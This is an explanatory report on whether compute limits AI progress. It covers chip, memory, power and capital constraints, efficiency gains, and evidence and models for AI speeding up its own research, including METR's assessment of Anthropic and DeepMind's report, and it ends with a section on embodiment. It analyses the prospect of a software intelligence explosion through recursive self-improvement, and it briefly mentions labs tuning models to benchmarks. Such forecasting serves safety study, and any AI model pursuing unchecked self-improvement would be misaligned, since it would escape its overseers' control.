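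Epoch adjusted this calculation to match 111 real test runs, in which chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Its final estimate is 20 billion output tokens per second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for prompts of 25,000 and 500 million for prompts of 128,000. Coding agents work with long prompts, so a shift towards agents uses more capacity even if the number of output tokens stays the same. Epoch expected capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

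Epoch used several rough indicators of demand. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers have both grown about tenfold a year. The worldwide total is about 5 billion tokens per second, including the tokens in prompts. Epoch also estimated how much the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily would need if they all used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. The result was between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With the longest prompts, the chips could supply only 500 million output tokens per second, enough for the low end of that range but not for most of it.

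If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, even a fourfold surplus of capacity disappears in about 15 months. Capacity could reasonably grow 2.5-fold or 4.6-fold a year instead, but demand would still grow at least twice as fast.

The tenfold figure is weak evidence of a shortage because it counts tokens that companies served, so the existing chips must have been enough to produce them. Companies managed this with more efficient software and smaller models, and lower prices attracted more use. The figure doesn't show that demand for the largest models at a fixed price has grown tenfold. Better evidence of a shortage is that Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times. Epoch AI expects the price of output from large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller models that will soon match today's best.

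### Chip factories and memory

A working data centre needs chips, memory, electricity and a building in nearly fixed proportions. More of one therefore does little to make up for a shortage of another, and the scarcest one limits total computing power.

Manufacturers make an AI chip by etching circuits onto silicon to form a processor, then joining the processor to stacks of memory, a step called packaging. Packaging and memory limited AI chip output in 2025, but the supply of processors did not, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more.

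Chip output can jump when the factories already exist. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The new chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. New factories usually take several years to go from the decision to build to full production.

Memory has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the fast memory beside the processor at 63% of component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. The memory shortage has also reached ordinary computers. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?* shows the price of one type of computer memory rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and expects little relief before new factories open in 2028. This is one blogger's forecast, but it fits the time factories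 take to build.

Even a tight supply of memory would allow a great deal of AI work. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models. The lowest figure is slightly above Epoch's estimate of about 30 million software engineers worldwide.

### Electricity and construction

AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* shows the record for computing power doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. The largest sites therefore get about 40% more computing from each watt every year. Better chips ease the power limit, but they account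 for only part of the growth in computing power.

Electricity is cheap compared with the computers it runs. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. A company could pay twice the usual price for power with little effect on its total costs. Getting the power is harder than paying for it, because large gas turbines and new grid connections can take several years to arrive, and regulators or neighbours may object. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports that state regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply Oracle's Project Jupiter, and that Oracle issued a force majeure notice to protect itself if the project is late or never finished.

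Developers have taken the largest data centre sites from empty land to operation in under two years. By October 2026, however, some projects faced shortages of workers and turbines, slow permits and local opposition. Google had to stop work on two data centres in Finland after protests led to an environmental review. Goldman Sachs estimated that developers may complete only half of the planned capacity in the near term, though the plans are so ambitious that even half could mean rapid growth. Almost half of the capacity planned in the United States belongs to companies that have never built a data centre before, so some of those plans were probably never realistic.

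Unused chips would be a more direct sign that a lack of buildings or power is holding back compute. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. The stock was tripling every year, so a delay of about ten weeks between delivery and use is enough to explain the whole gap. Ten weeks is an ordinary time for installing computers, so these figures do not show that a lack of either was limiting compute in 2025. If the delays reported in late 2026 are serious, the gap should widen.

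### Capital

The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Super Data Science's *Tokenmaxxing vs AI Hardware Bottlenecks* puts the five biggest companies' spending on AI infrastructure at $725 billion in 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that such spending at five large companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding. Investment in data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Two more doublings would bring it to 5.6%, so spending cannot keep growing at this pace for many years unless AI also makes the economy much larger.

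A lab can commit to spending far more than it currently earns, as Anthropic has done. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In a November 2026 securities filing, it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the current rate. They would pay to build and equip about 23 one-gigawatt data centres.

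Labs have to make such bets because they order capacity a year or two before they know how much they can sell. In *The Compute Crunch*, Ojha quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, giving this as a reason for restraint. A lab that orders enough for tenfold growth and gets fivefold growth must pay for twice the compute it can use. Demand is hard to predict. Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Over a full year, the first rate would multiply revenue by 35 and the second by less than 5.

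Even so, money has not yet been the tightest limit. Epoch AI concluded in a study of Anthropic's expansion that a lack of financing is unlikely to stop compute from growing in the near future. But money could tighten faster than any other limit, since investors can change their minds in a week, while a memory factory takes years to build. Robots or AI systems that speed up construction could loosen the physical limits.

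### How far efficiency makes up for scarce chips

Each chip achieves more as models and software improve. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

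How fast costs fall depends on the task and on how new the score is. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles. The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. The price of the newest abilities therefore reflects profit margins as well as compute.

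Other estimates are lower or vary more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work with rates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, and part may come from investors subsidizing prices. The economist Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objects that AI companies have been selling at a loss, which makes the technology look cheaper than it is.

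These are prices for running models, and the savings in training may not match them. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Using the 13-fold figure for training would therefore badly overstate gains in algorithmic efficiency, at least for small models.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency may also depend on compute growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) find that much algorithmic progress improves efficiency only at large scale. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers, the kind behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

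Scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.12 and a new one 0.15, and both do equally well with one unit of compute. To match what the new method achieves with C units, a developer using the old method needs C^(0.15/0.12), or C^1.25, units. The new method is therefore C^0.25 times as efficient, which is 10 times at 10,000 units and 100 times at 100 million. A developer who compared the two methods using only one unit of compute would see no benefit.

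The measured efficiency of the new method then keeps rising after its invention, but only because developers train larger models. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, this one invention multiplies efficiency by 5^0.25, or about 1.5, each year. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the multiplier is about 1.26, and if compute stops growing, the invention produces no further gain.

How much future progress will work this way is uncertain. The result depends heavily on one unusually important invention and on extrapolating from experiments much smaller than today's training runs. Many smaller improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, and such gains could continue on a fixed stock of chips.

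Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which someone has to train first, so the rapid fall in running costs does not show that small models can improve without more compute. Fewer new chips would also leave labs with less compute for experiments to find better methods. A forecast in which chip supply slows but efficiency keeps improving at its old rate is therefore probably too optimistic.

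## Whether compute limits AI research done by AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion might not follow if improvements become harder to find or if the machines run short of another input. Sceptics most often name compute as that input. Both sides of the debate over a software intelligence explosion can accept that AI will soon do most of a researcher's work, but they disagree about how much faster AI would then improve on a fixed stock of chips.

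### Why faster researchers may queue for chips

AI researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new method will work. They have to train one model with it and one without it, and compare the two. Suppose that preparing such a test takes two days, the training runs take three days on 500 chips, and interpreting the results takes one day. If AI does the preparation and interpretation ten times as fast, the test takes 3.3 days instead of six, because the training runs still take three days on the same chips.

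Researchers can avoid idle days by testing several ideas at once, but each test needs its own chips. A lab with 5,000 chips can run ten of these tests at a time, or about 100 a month. If its researchers used to prepare 80 tests a month and AI lets them prepare 800, the lab can run only one in eight. The extra ideas still have some value, because the lab can choose the most promising 100. It can also stop failing runs early and try ideas on smaller models first. Much of the debate is about how much compute a lab can replace with labour in these ways.

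AI researchers also need chips to run on. Whitfill and Wu model the amount of AI labour as inference compute times algorithmic efficiency, divided by the compute needed to run one AI researcher. If a lab has a fixed stock of chips, running more AI researchers therefore leaves fewer chips for experiments. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more researchers, so AI labour can grow without new hardware, whereas experiment compute, counted in FLOP, needs more hardware to grow.

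Sceptics add that researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more experiments than the last. Once a lab has cut the compute each experiment uses as far as it can, progress on a fixed number of chips will slow, however many AI researchers are writing code.

### The case that the limit is weak

Tom Davidson set out that objection in a 2025 note for Forethought and explained why he found it unconvincing. The objection relies on estimates from other industries, where economists usually find that labour and capital are complements, with ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. Epoch AI cited an estimate for US manufacturing, σ = 0.7, and argued that complementarity of this strength would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. With equal weights on labour and compute, the same complementarity would cap AI progress at five or six times its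 current pace.

Davidson replies that those estimates describe firms that hired more workers, whereas AI could also supply smarter and faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. If so, a lab staffed with such researchers could already reach the maximum speed that the manufacturing estimate implies. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and researchers may overestimate what the best people in their field could do without extra chips.

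Davidson also argues that the experiments needed for AI research take less compute as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. The number of experiments can therefore grow during a software intelligence explosion even though the number of chips does not.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. If each one takes 1% of a lab's compute, better algorithms will make the resulting models more capable, but the lab can still run only 100 experiments at a time. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments, and that past progress counts against the sceptic's argument. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of compute, so the world could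 run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the stock of compute 3.3-fold, as they have recently, the number of possible near-frontier experiments falls by about a third each year.

This history shows that progress continued despite a shortage of large experiments, but the shortage may still have slowed it. The labs were also hiring quickly, and the additional researchers may have made up for having fewer large experiments. Small experiments are also not always a good guide to results at larger scale, because the advantage of some methods, such as transformers, grows with compute.

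Davidson also argues that the ceiling is higher than ρ = −1 implies. At that value, trillions of the most intelligent researchers possible could only double the pace of progress. After discussing with AI researchers what abundant labour could do, Davidson finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. Abundant labour could, for example, optimise every part of the software, design better experiments and find wholly new approaches. A washing machine factory has fewer such opportunities. There may also be several routes to better AI, some of which need few large experiments, and only one has to work. These are judgements, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

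Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so limited compute would have little effect on the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it later. That may understate the early effect, because with ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, a thousandfold increase in research labour makes progress about 10 times as fast, rather than 32 times as fast with ρ = 0. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software gains alone will at some point multiply effective training compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency) by 100,000 in under a year.

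### What four labs bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in each lab's compute per employee with changes in the price of compute relative to wages. When they treated compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

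An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Over several years, a lab doubles its staff, uses 12 times as much compute for research, and uses 12 times as much for its largest training run. Over the same period, the price of compute halves relative to wages.

| Input | Its price relative to wages | Amount per employee | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Halves | Rises 6-fold | 2.6 |
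| Experiments as large as the largest run | Rises 6-fold | Halves | 0.4 |

An experiment of the largest size now takes 12 times as much compute. The price of compute has halved relative to wages, so each of these experiments costs six times as much relative to wages. The lab can afford only as many of them as before, although it has twice as many employees, and its spending on compute has tripled relative to its wage bill. If the input is compute, the lab bought much more of it as it became cheaper, as one would expect of a good substitute for labour. But the lab also kept paying for large experiments when they became far more expensive, which suggests, if they are the input, that its researchers could not do without them.

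The first version rests on better data. But adding the size of the largest training run changed the result completely, which favours the second version, because the addition should have made no difference if raw compute were the right input.

Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their staff numbers did not separate researchers from sales or operations staff. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's later estimates suggest instead that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute that year. Using the wrong fraction would not affect the results if the true fraction stayed constant, but any change in it would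 distort both estimates.

The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute weakens the second version most, because it means the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The second version explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since they calculated research compute from the same training figures that they used to explain it.

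Even perfect data from those years might not show what happens when AI does the research. The second version assumes that researchers' ability to extrapolate from small experiments stays constant. Suppose people need a run a hundredth the size of a large one to predict its outcome, but AI researchers need only a run a thousandth the size. The same chips would then support ten times as many useful experiments. Labour would be replacing compute in a way that can't be seen in data on the labs' past purchases.

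### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By 2026, AI was doing enough research for outsiders to look for its effects directly. The most detailed outside study of one lab is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

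Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence allows more than one interpretation. Outsiders therefore have to take several of the main conclusions on trust.

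METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

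The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the gap. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later rise and mean that the real acceleration was smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Part of the change may also be a jump rather than a faster trend. Mythos, a model family larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models, scored unusually well. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous author, redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats the unreleased models as evidence that the trend also sped up, though the released models alone could suggest only a jump. Including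 the newest of the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Its reasons are redacted. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

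The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to deserve much of the credit. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in this way until late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same one-off change in training methods a year later. This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 well. It is harder to judge for October 2026, because METR's reasons for thinking that AI had taken over by then are not public.

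### From doubled progress to tenfold faster researchers

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the assessment, estimates in three steps that AI sped researchers up roughly tenfold.

Capability depends on effective training compute, which is the amount of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Algorithmic progress must become three times as fast if algorithms used to supply half of the proportional growth in effective compute, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and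 AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need experiments to find better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that σ is 1, so the rate of progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Research labour would then have to become 4 to 9 times as productive to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast without more experiment compute.

The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. When progress doubles in speed, the easy improvements run out twice as fast, and Anthropic cannot hire fast enough to compensate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months of this, researchers must be about ten times as productive. The estimate is very uncertain, though Anthropic employees report a speed-up of about 12-fold.

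A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day in the outside world. Giving each researcher a team of ten would help less, since people in a team have to coordinate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as one where Anthropic would be indifferent between having its current AI tools and having no AI but employees who could do four hours' work in every hour. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the piece, thought it very unlikely that Mythos had achieved even a fourfold speed-up.

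The agreement between Cotra's tenfold figure and the employees' 12-fold figure only weakly supports either one. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey of this kind provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

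The second step is also sensitive to the weight on labour. With a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, labour would need to become 3.5 to 7.4 times as productive. With a weight of one-third, close to what the labs' spending suggests, it would need to become 8 to 27 times as productive. With equal weights and σ as low as 0.5, no speed-up in labour could more than double progress in algorithms unless experiment compute grew too.

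### How much extra experiment compute contributed

Anthropic's experiment compute may well have grown faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but published no such finding about experiment compute. Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic employee who describes being limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

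Tadepalli starts from a model of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

The benefit of one more unit of compute is then proportional to (labour/compute)^0.55. Suppose AI makes research labour K times as productive. Each extra chip becomes more useful, so the lab buys more. If the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same, the lab stops buying when its compute has also grown K-fold, because the benefit of another chip is then back at its old level. Progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast.

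If K is 2, for instance, the rise in labour makes progress 1.46 times as fast and the rise in compute makes it 1.37 times as fast. Together they double it. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, labour supplies 55% of the increase and compute 45%. Applied to the 80% that METR credits to AI, this gives

- 0.55 × 80 = 44 points for AI
- 0.45 × 80 = 36 points for added experiment compute

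METR attributes the remaining 20 points to other causes.

The split matters a lot for Cotra's calculation. If experiment compute grows in step with research labour, researchers need to be only 2 to 3 times as productive, rather than 4 to 9 times, to make algorithms progress 2 to 3 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI's doubling of progress would then be less remarkable and would depend on a large supply of chips.

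Tadepalli concedes that each extra unit of compute probably costs a lab more than the last. To get more compute for experiments, the lab has to buy chips or take them from training and paying customers. If the cost of an extra unit rises by e% when the lab uses 1% more compute, the lab buys less compute than it would at a constant price, and AI's share of the joint contribution of AI and compute becomes (0.55 + e)/(1 + e).

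| Cost of an extra unit of compute each time compute doubles | AI's share | Points for AI | Points for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55% | 44 | 36 |
| Rises 1.4-fold | 70% | 56 | 24 |
| Doubles | 78% | 62 | 18 |
| Rises 2.4-fold | 80% | 64 | 16 |
| No more available at any price | 100% | 80 | 0 |

According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculated that the cost must rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for AI's share to reach 80%. A much smaller rise of 40% per doubling still moves 12 points from compute to AI. In 2026 Anthropic was so short of compute that it cut its users' quotas at peak hours, so using chips for experiments probably had a rising cost in lost business, whatever their market price. On this assumption alone, 44 points looks too low for AI.

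Other assumptions could lower AI's share. If labour and compute are complements, the lab needs the extra chips more, and AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling. Ho and Whitfill's spending-based weight of 0.67 for compute would attribute only about 26 of the 80 points to AI at a constant price.

Anthropic may also have been unable to adjust its use of compute quickly. Under Greenblatt's weights, AI's share reaches 80% if experiment compute grew by less than a third of the best amount on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli finds such a shortfall hard to believe after a full year, since labs watch their allocation of compute closely. New data centres take a year or two to become available, but a lab can reassign its existing chips much sooner.

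METR and Tadepalli may disagree less than the gap between their numbers would imply. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI set off the whole 80%, including the part that came through compute. That is a sensible way to assign credit for what happened, but a software intelligence explosion depends on how much of the acceleration would remain without extra chips. In the example with K = 2, progress would be 1.46 times as fast rather than twice as fast. Tadepalli therefore favours regulation that restricts R&D compute.

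The same distinction applies to METR's forecast that no obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli accepts the forecast for experiments because Anthropic can keep adding compute. The forecast is therefore little evidence of what would happen at a lab with a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of individual bottlenecks.

### Google DeepMind and the strength of the feedback loop

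By contrast, Google DeepMind, which has comparable ambitions and uses chips designed by Google, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt, October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

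The last figure suggests that human attention may have held back DeepMind's research more than compute did. If people must guide most changes, much of the work takes as long as before, even when AI writes the code faster. DeepMind may also have had weaker coding agents than Anthropic, or used them differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute or of human attention. It does show that having AI write most of the code is not enough to speed up progress noticeably.

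Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, later gave AI more credit. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The two statements can both be true if AI's contribution grew quickly that autumn, or if AI helped a great deal but only kept progress on its old trend as ideas got harder to find. The October report is stronger evidence on whether progress accelerated, because it rests on a measured trend.

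Even a real acceleration may not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that, with human labour and compute held fixed, progress would keep accelerating only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using speed-ups that AI engineers reported, they estimated that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point makes research 2.4 times as productive, while a 15% gain makes it four times as productive.

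A return below the threshold is compatible with METR's finding, because better AI can double the pace of progress while labs are also adding chips and staff, even if the pace would fall back once those inputs stopped growing. The 9% estimate is too high if engineers overstate how much AI helps them. But the return has been rising, so an average since the first coding agents probably understates its level in late 2026. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

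They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a clear score, from the broader abilities that most economically valuable work requires. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so AI could be getting better at its own research faster than at other work. Cunningham and colleagues ask the labs to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide R&D spending between staff, data, experiments and inference. The spending figures would also test Tadepalli's split by showing whether Anthropic's experiment compute grew as much as the model predicts.

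## Whether intelligence needs a body

The learning claim is at its most ambitious when the missing interaction is physical. If no system can become generally intelligent without a body, even a lab with unlimited chips will have to wait for good robots. But people who say that intelligence needs a body can mean quite different things:

- A body is necessary for intelligence. A system without one will always lack some general ability, such as reasoning or understanding, however much data it trains on.
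- A body makes learning faster. A system without one can reach the same ability, but needs far more data or compute.
- Only bodily skills, such as tying a knot, require a body.

One clear case of general intelligence without a body would refute the claim that intelligence needs one. If models without bodies still lagged in general ability as they grew, that would support the claim. To test whether a body speeds up learning, researchers need to give learners the same information, let only some of them act, and measure how much experience each one needs. If only bodily skills require a body, systems without one should fall behind only at physical work.

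Robotics limits AI progress in general only if intelligence requires a body, or if learning without one is too slow to be practical.

### The kitten carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published a well-known experiment on whether animals must act to learn to see. They reared kittens in the dark and placed them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk, and it pulled the other along as it moved. Both saw much the same changes in the scene, but only the walking kitten controlled them.

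Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow drop on one side and what looks like a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had only ridden showed no sign that they could. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to develop visual skills.

Hein, Held and a colleague reported follow-up experiments in 1970. In one, each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while being carried. It later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second, so being carried had not simply made kittens timid. In another, kittens that had only ridden were later allowed to walk. They learned a simple visual skill but needed more hours of practice than kittens that had always walked, which looks more like slower learning than a permanent gap.

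Other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that carried kittens paid less attention. In their experiment, some kittens that could not walk watched toy cars race around a track, while others drove a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to judge depth, but kittens with similar exposure to light and less to interest them did not. The go-cart kittens still controlled their own movement, so the kittens that watched toy cars are the better evidence against Held and Hein. Attention could also explain the result with one eye, if kittens looked less carefully while someone was carrying them.

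Later studies also conflicted with Held's experiments on adults. In his experiments, people wearing prisms that shifted everything sideways learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if they moved in a wheelchair, whether someone pushed them or they controlled it themselves. Other groups found that people could adapt when someone else moved them, and sometimes without moving at all.

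These experiments compare learners that act with learners that don't, and every kitten and volunteer had a body. At most, they show that acting speeds up learning to use vision to guide movement. They provide little evidence about reasoning. A program that steers a camera through a simulated room would also count as an active learner, even without a physical body.

### What people blind from birth know about seeing

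Blindness from birth removes only one sense, so it shows how well language, touch and hearing can make up for missing experience. The National Eye Institute (2021) describes research at Johns Hopkins University which found that people born blind expect two bananas to be the same colour and understand why. This contradicts the philosopher John Locke, who thought that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but could not understand colour in any depth.

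Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate how similar verbs were in meaning. Each person judged 2,041 pairs. Some verbs described ways of looking, such as "peek" and "stare", and others ways of giving off light, such as "glow" and "flash". The two groups' judgements of these visual verbs were indistinguishable. Both groups separated a brief look from a long one and a steady light from an unsteady one. Similarity ratings capture only part of a word's meaning, but nobody could produce this pattern from a few memorised definitions.

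Blind people's knowledge of colours and shapes is patchier. Some blind adults arrange colours in the same circle as sighted people, with orange between red and yellow, while others arrange them very differently. Bedny and colleagues infer that people can learn how colours relate without seeing them, but that seeing them is an especially efficient way to learn. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites research in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Perhaps people seldom mention that bears are larger than cows because anyone who can see already knows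 it.

Blindness changes the brain far more than it changes what people know. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (Bedny and Saxe, 2012) reviews evidence that brain areas that normally process sight help process language in people born blind. But blind people think about objects, actions and other people's minds much as sighted people do, and use the same brain systems.

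Blind children do start more slowly, with a spoken vocabulary about half a year behind that of sighted children on average. This fits the speed claim, at least for early language. The evidence as a whole shows that general intelligence doesn't require sight, but blind people still touch, hear and move, so it doesn't show that intelligence can do without a body.

### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that every definition led only to more characters, and would never learn what any of them stood for. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad thought that symbolic AI, which works by applying rules to symbols, was in this position, and that its outputs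 had meaning only because people interpreted them.

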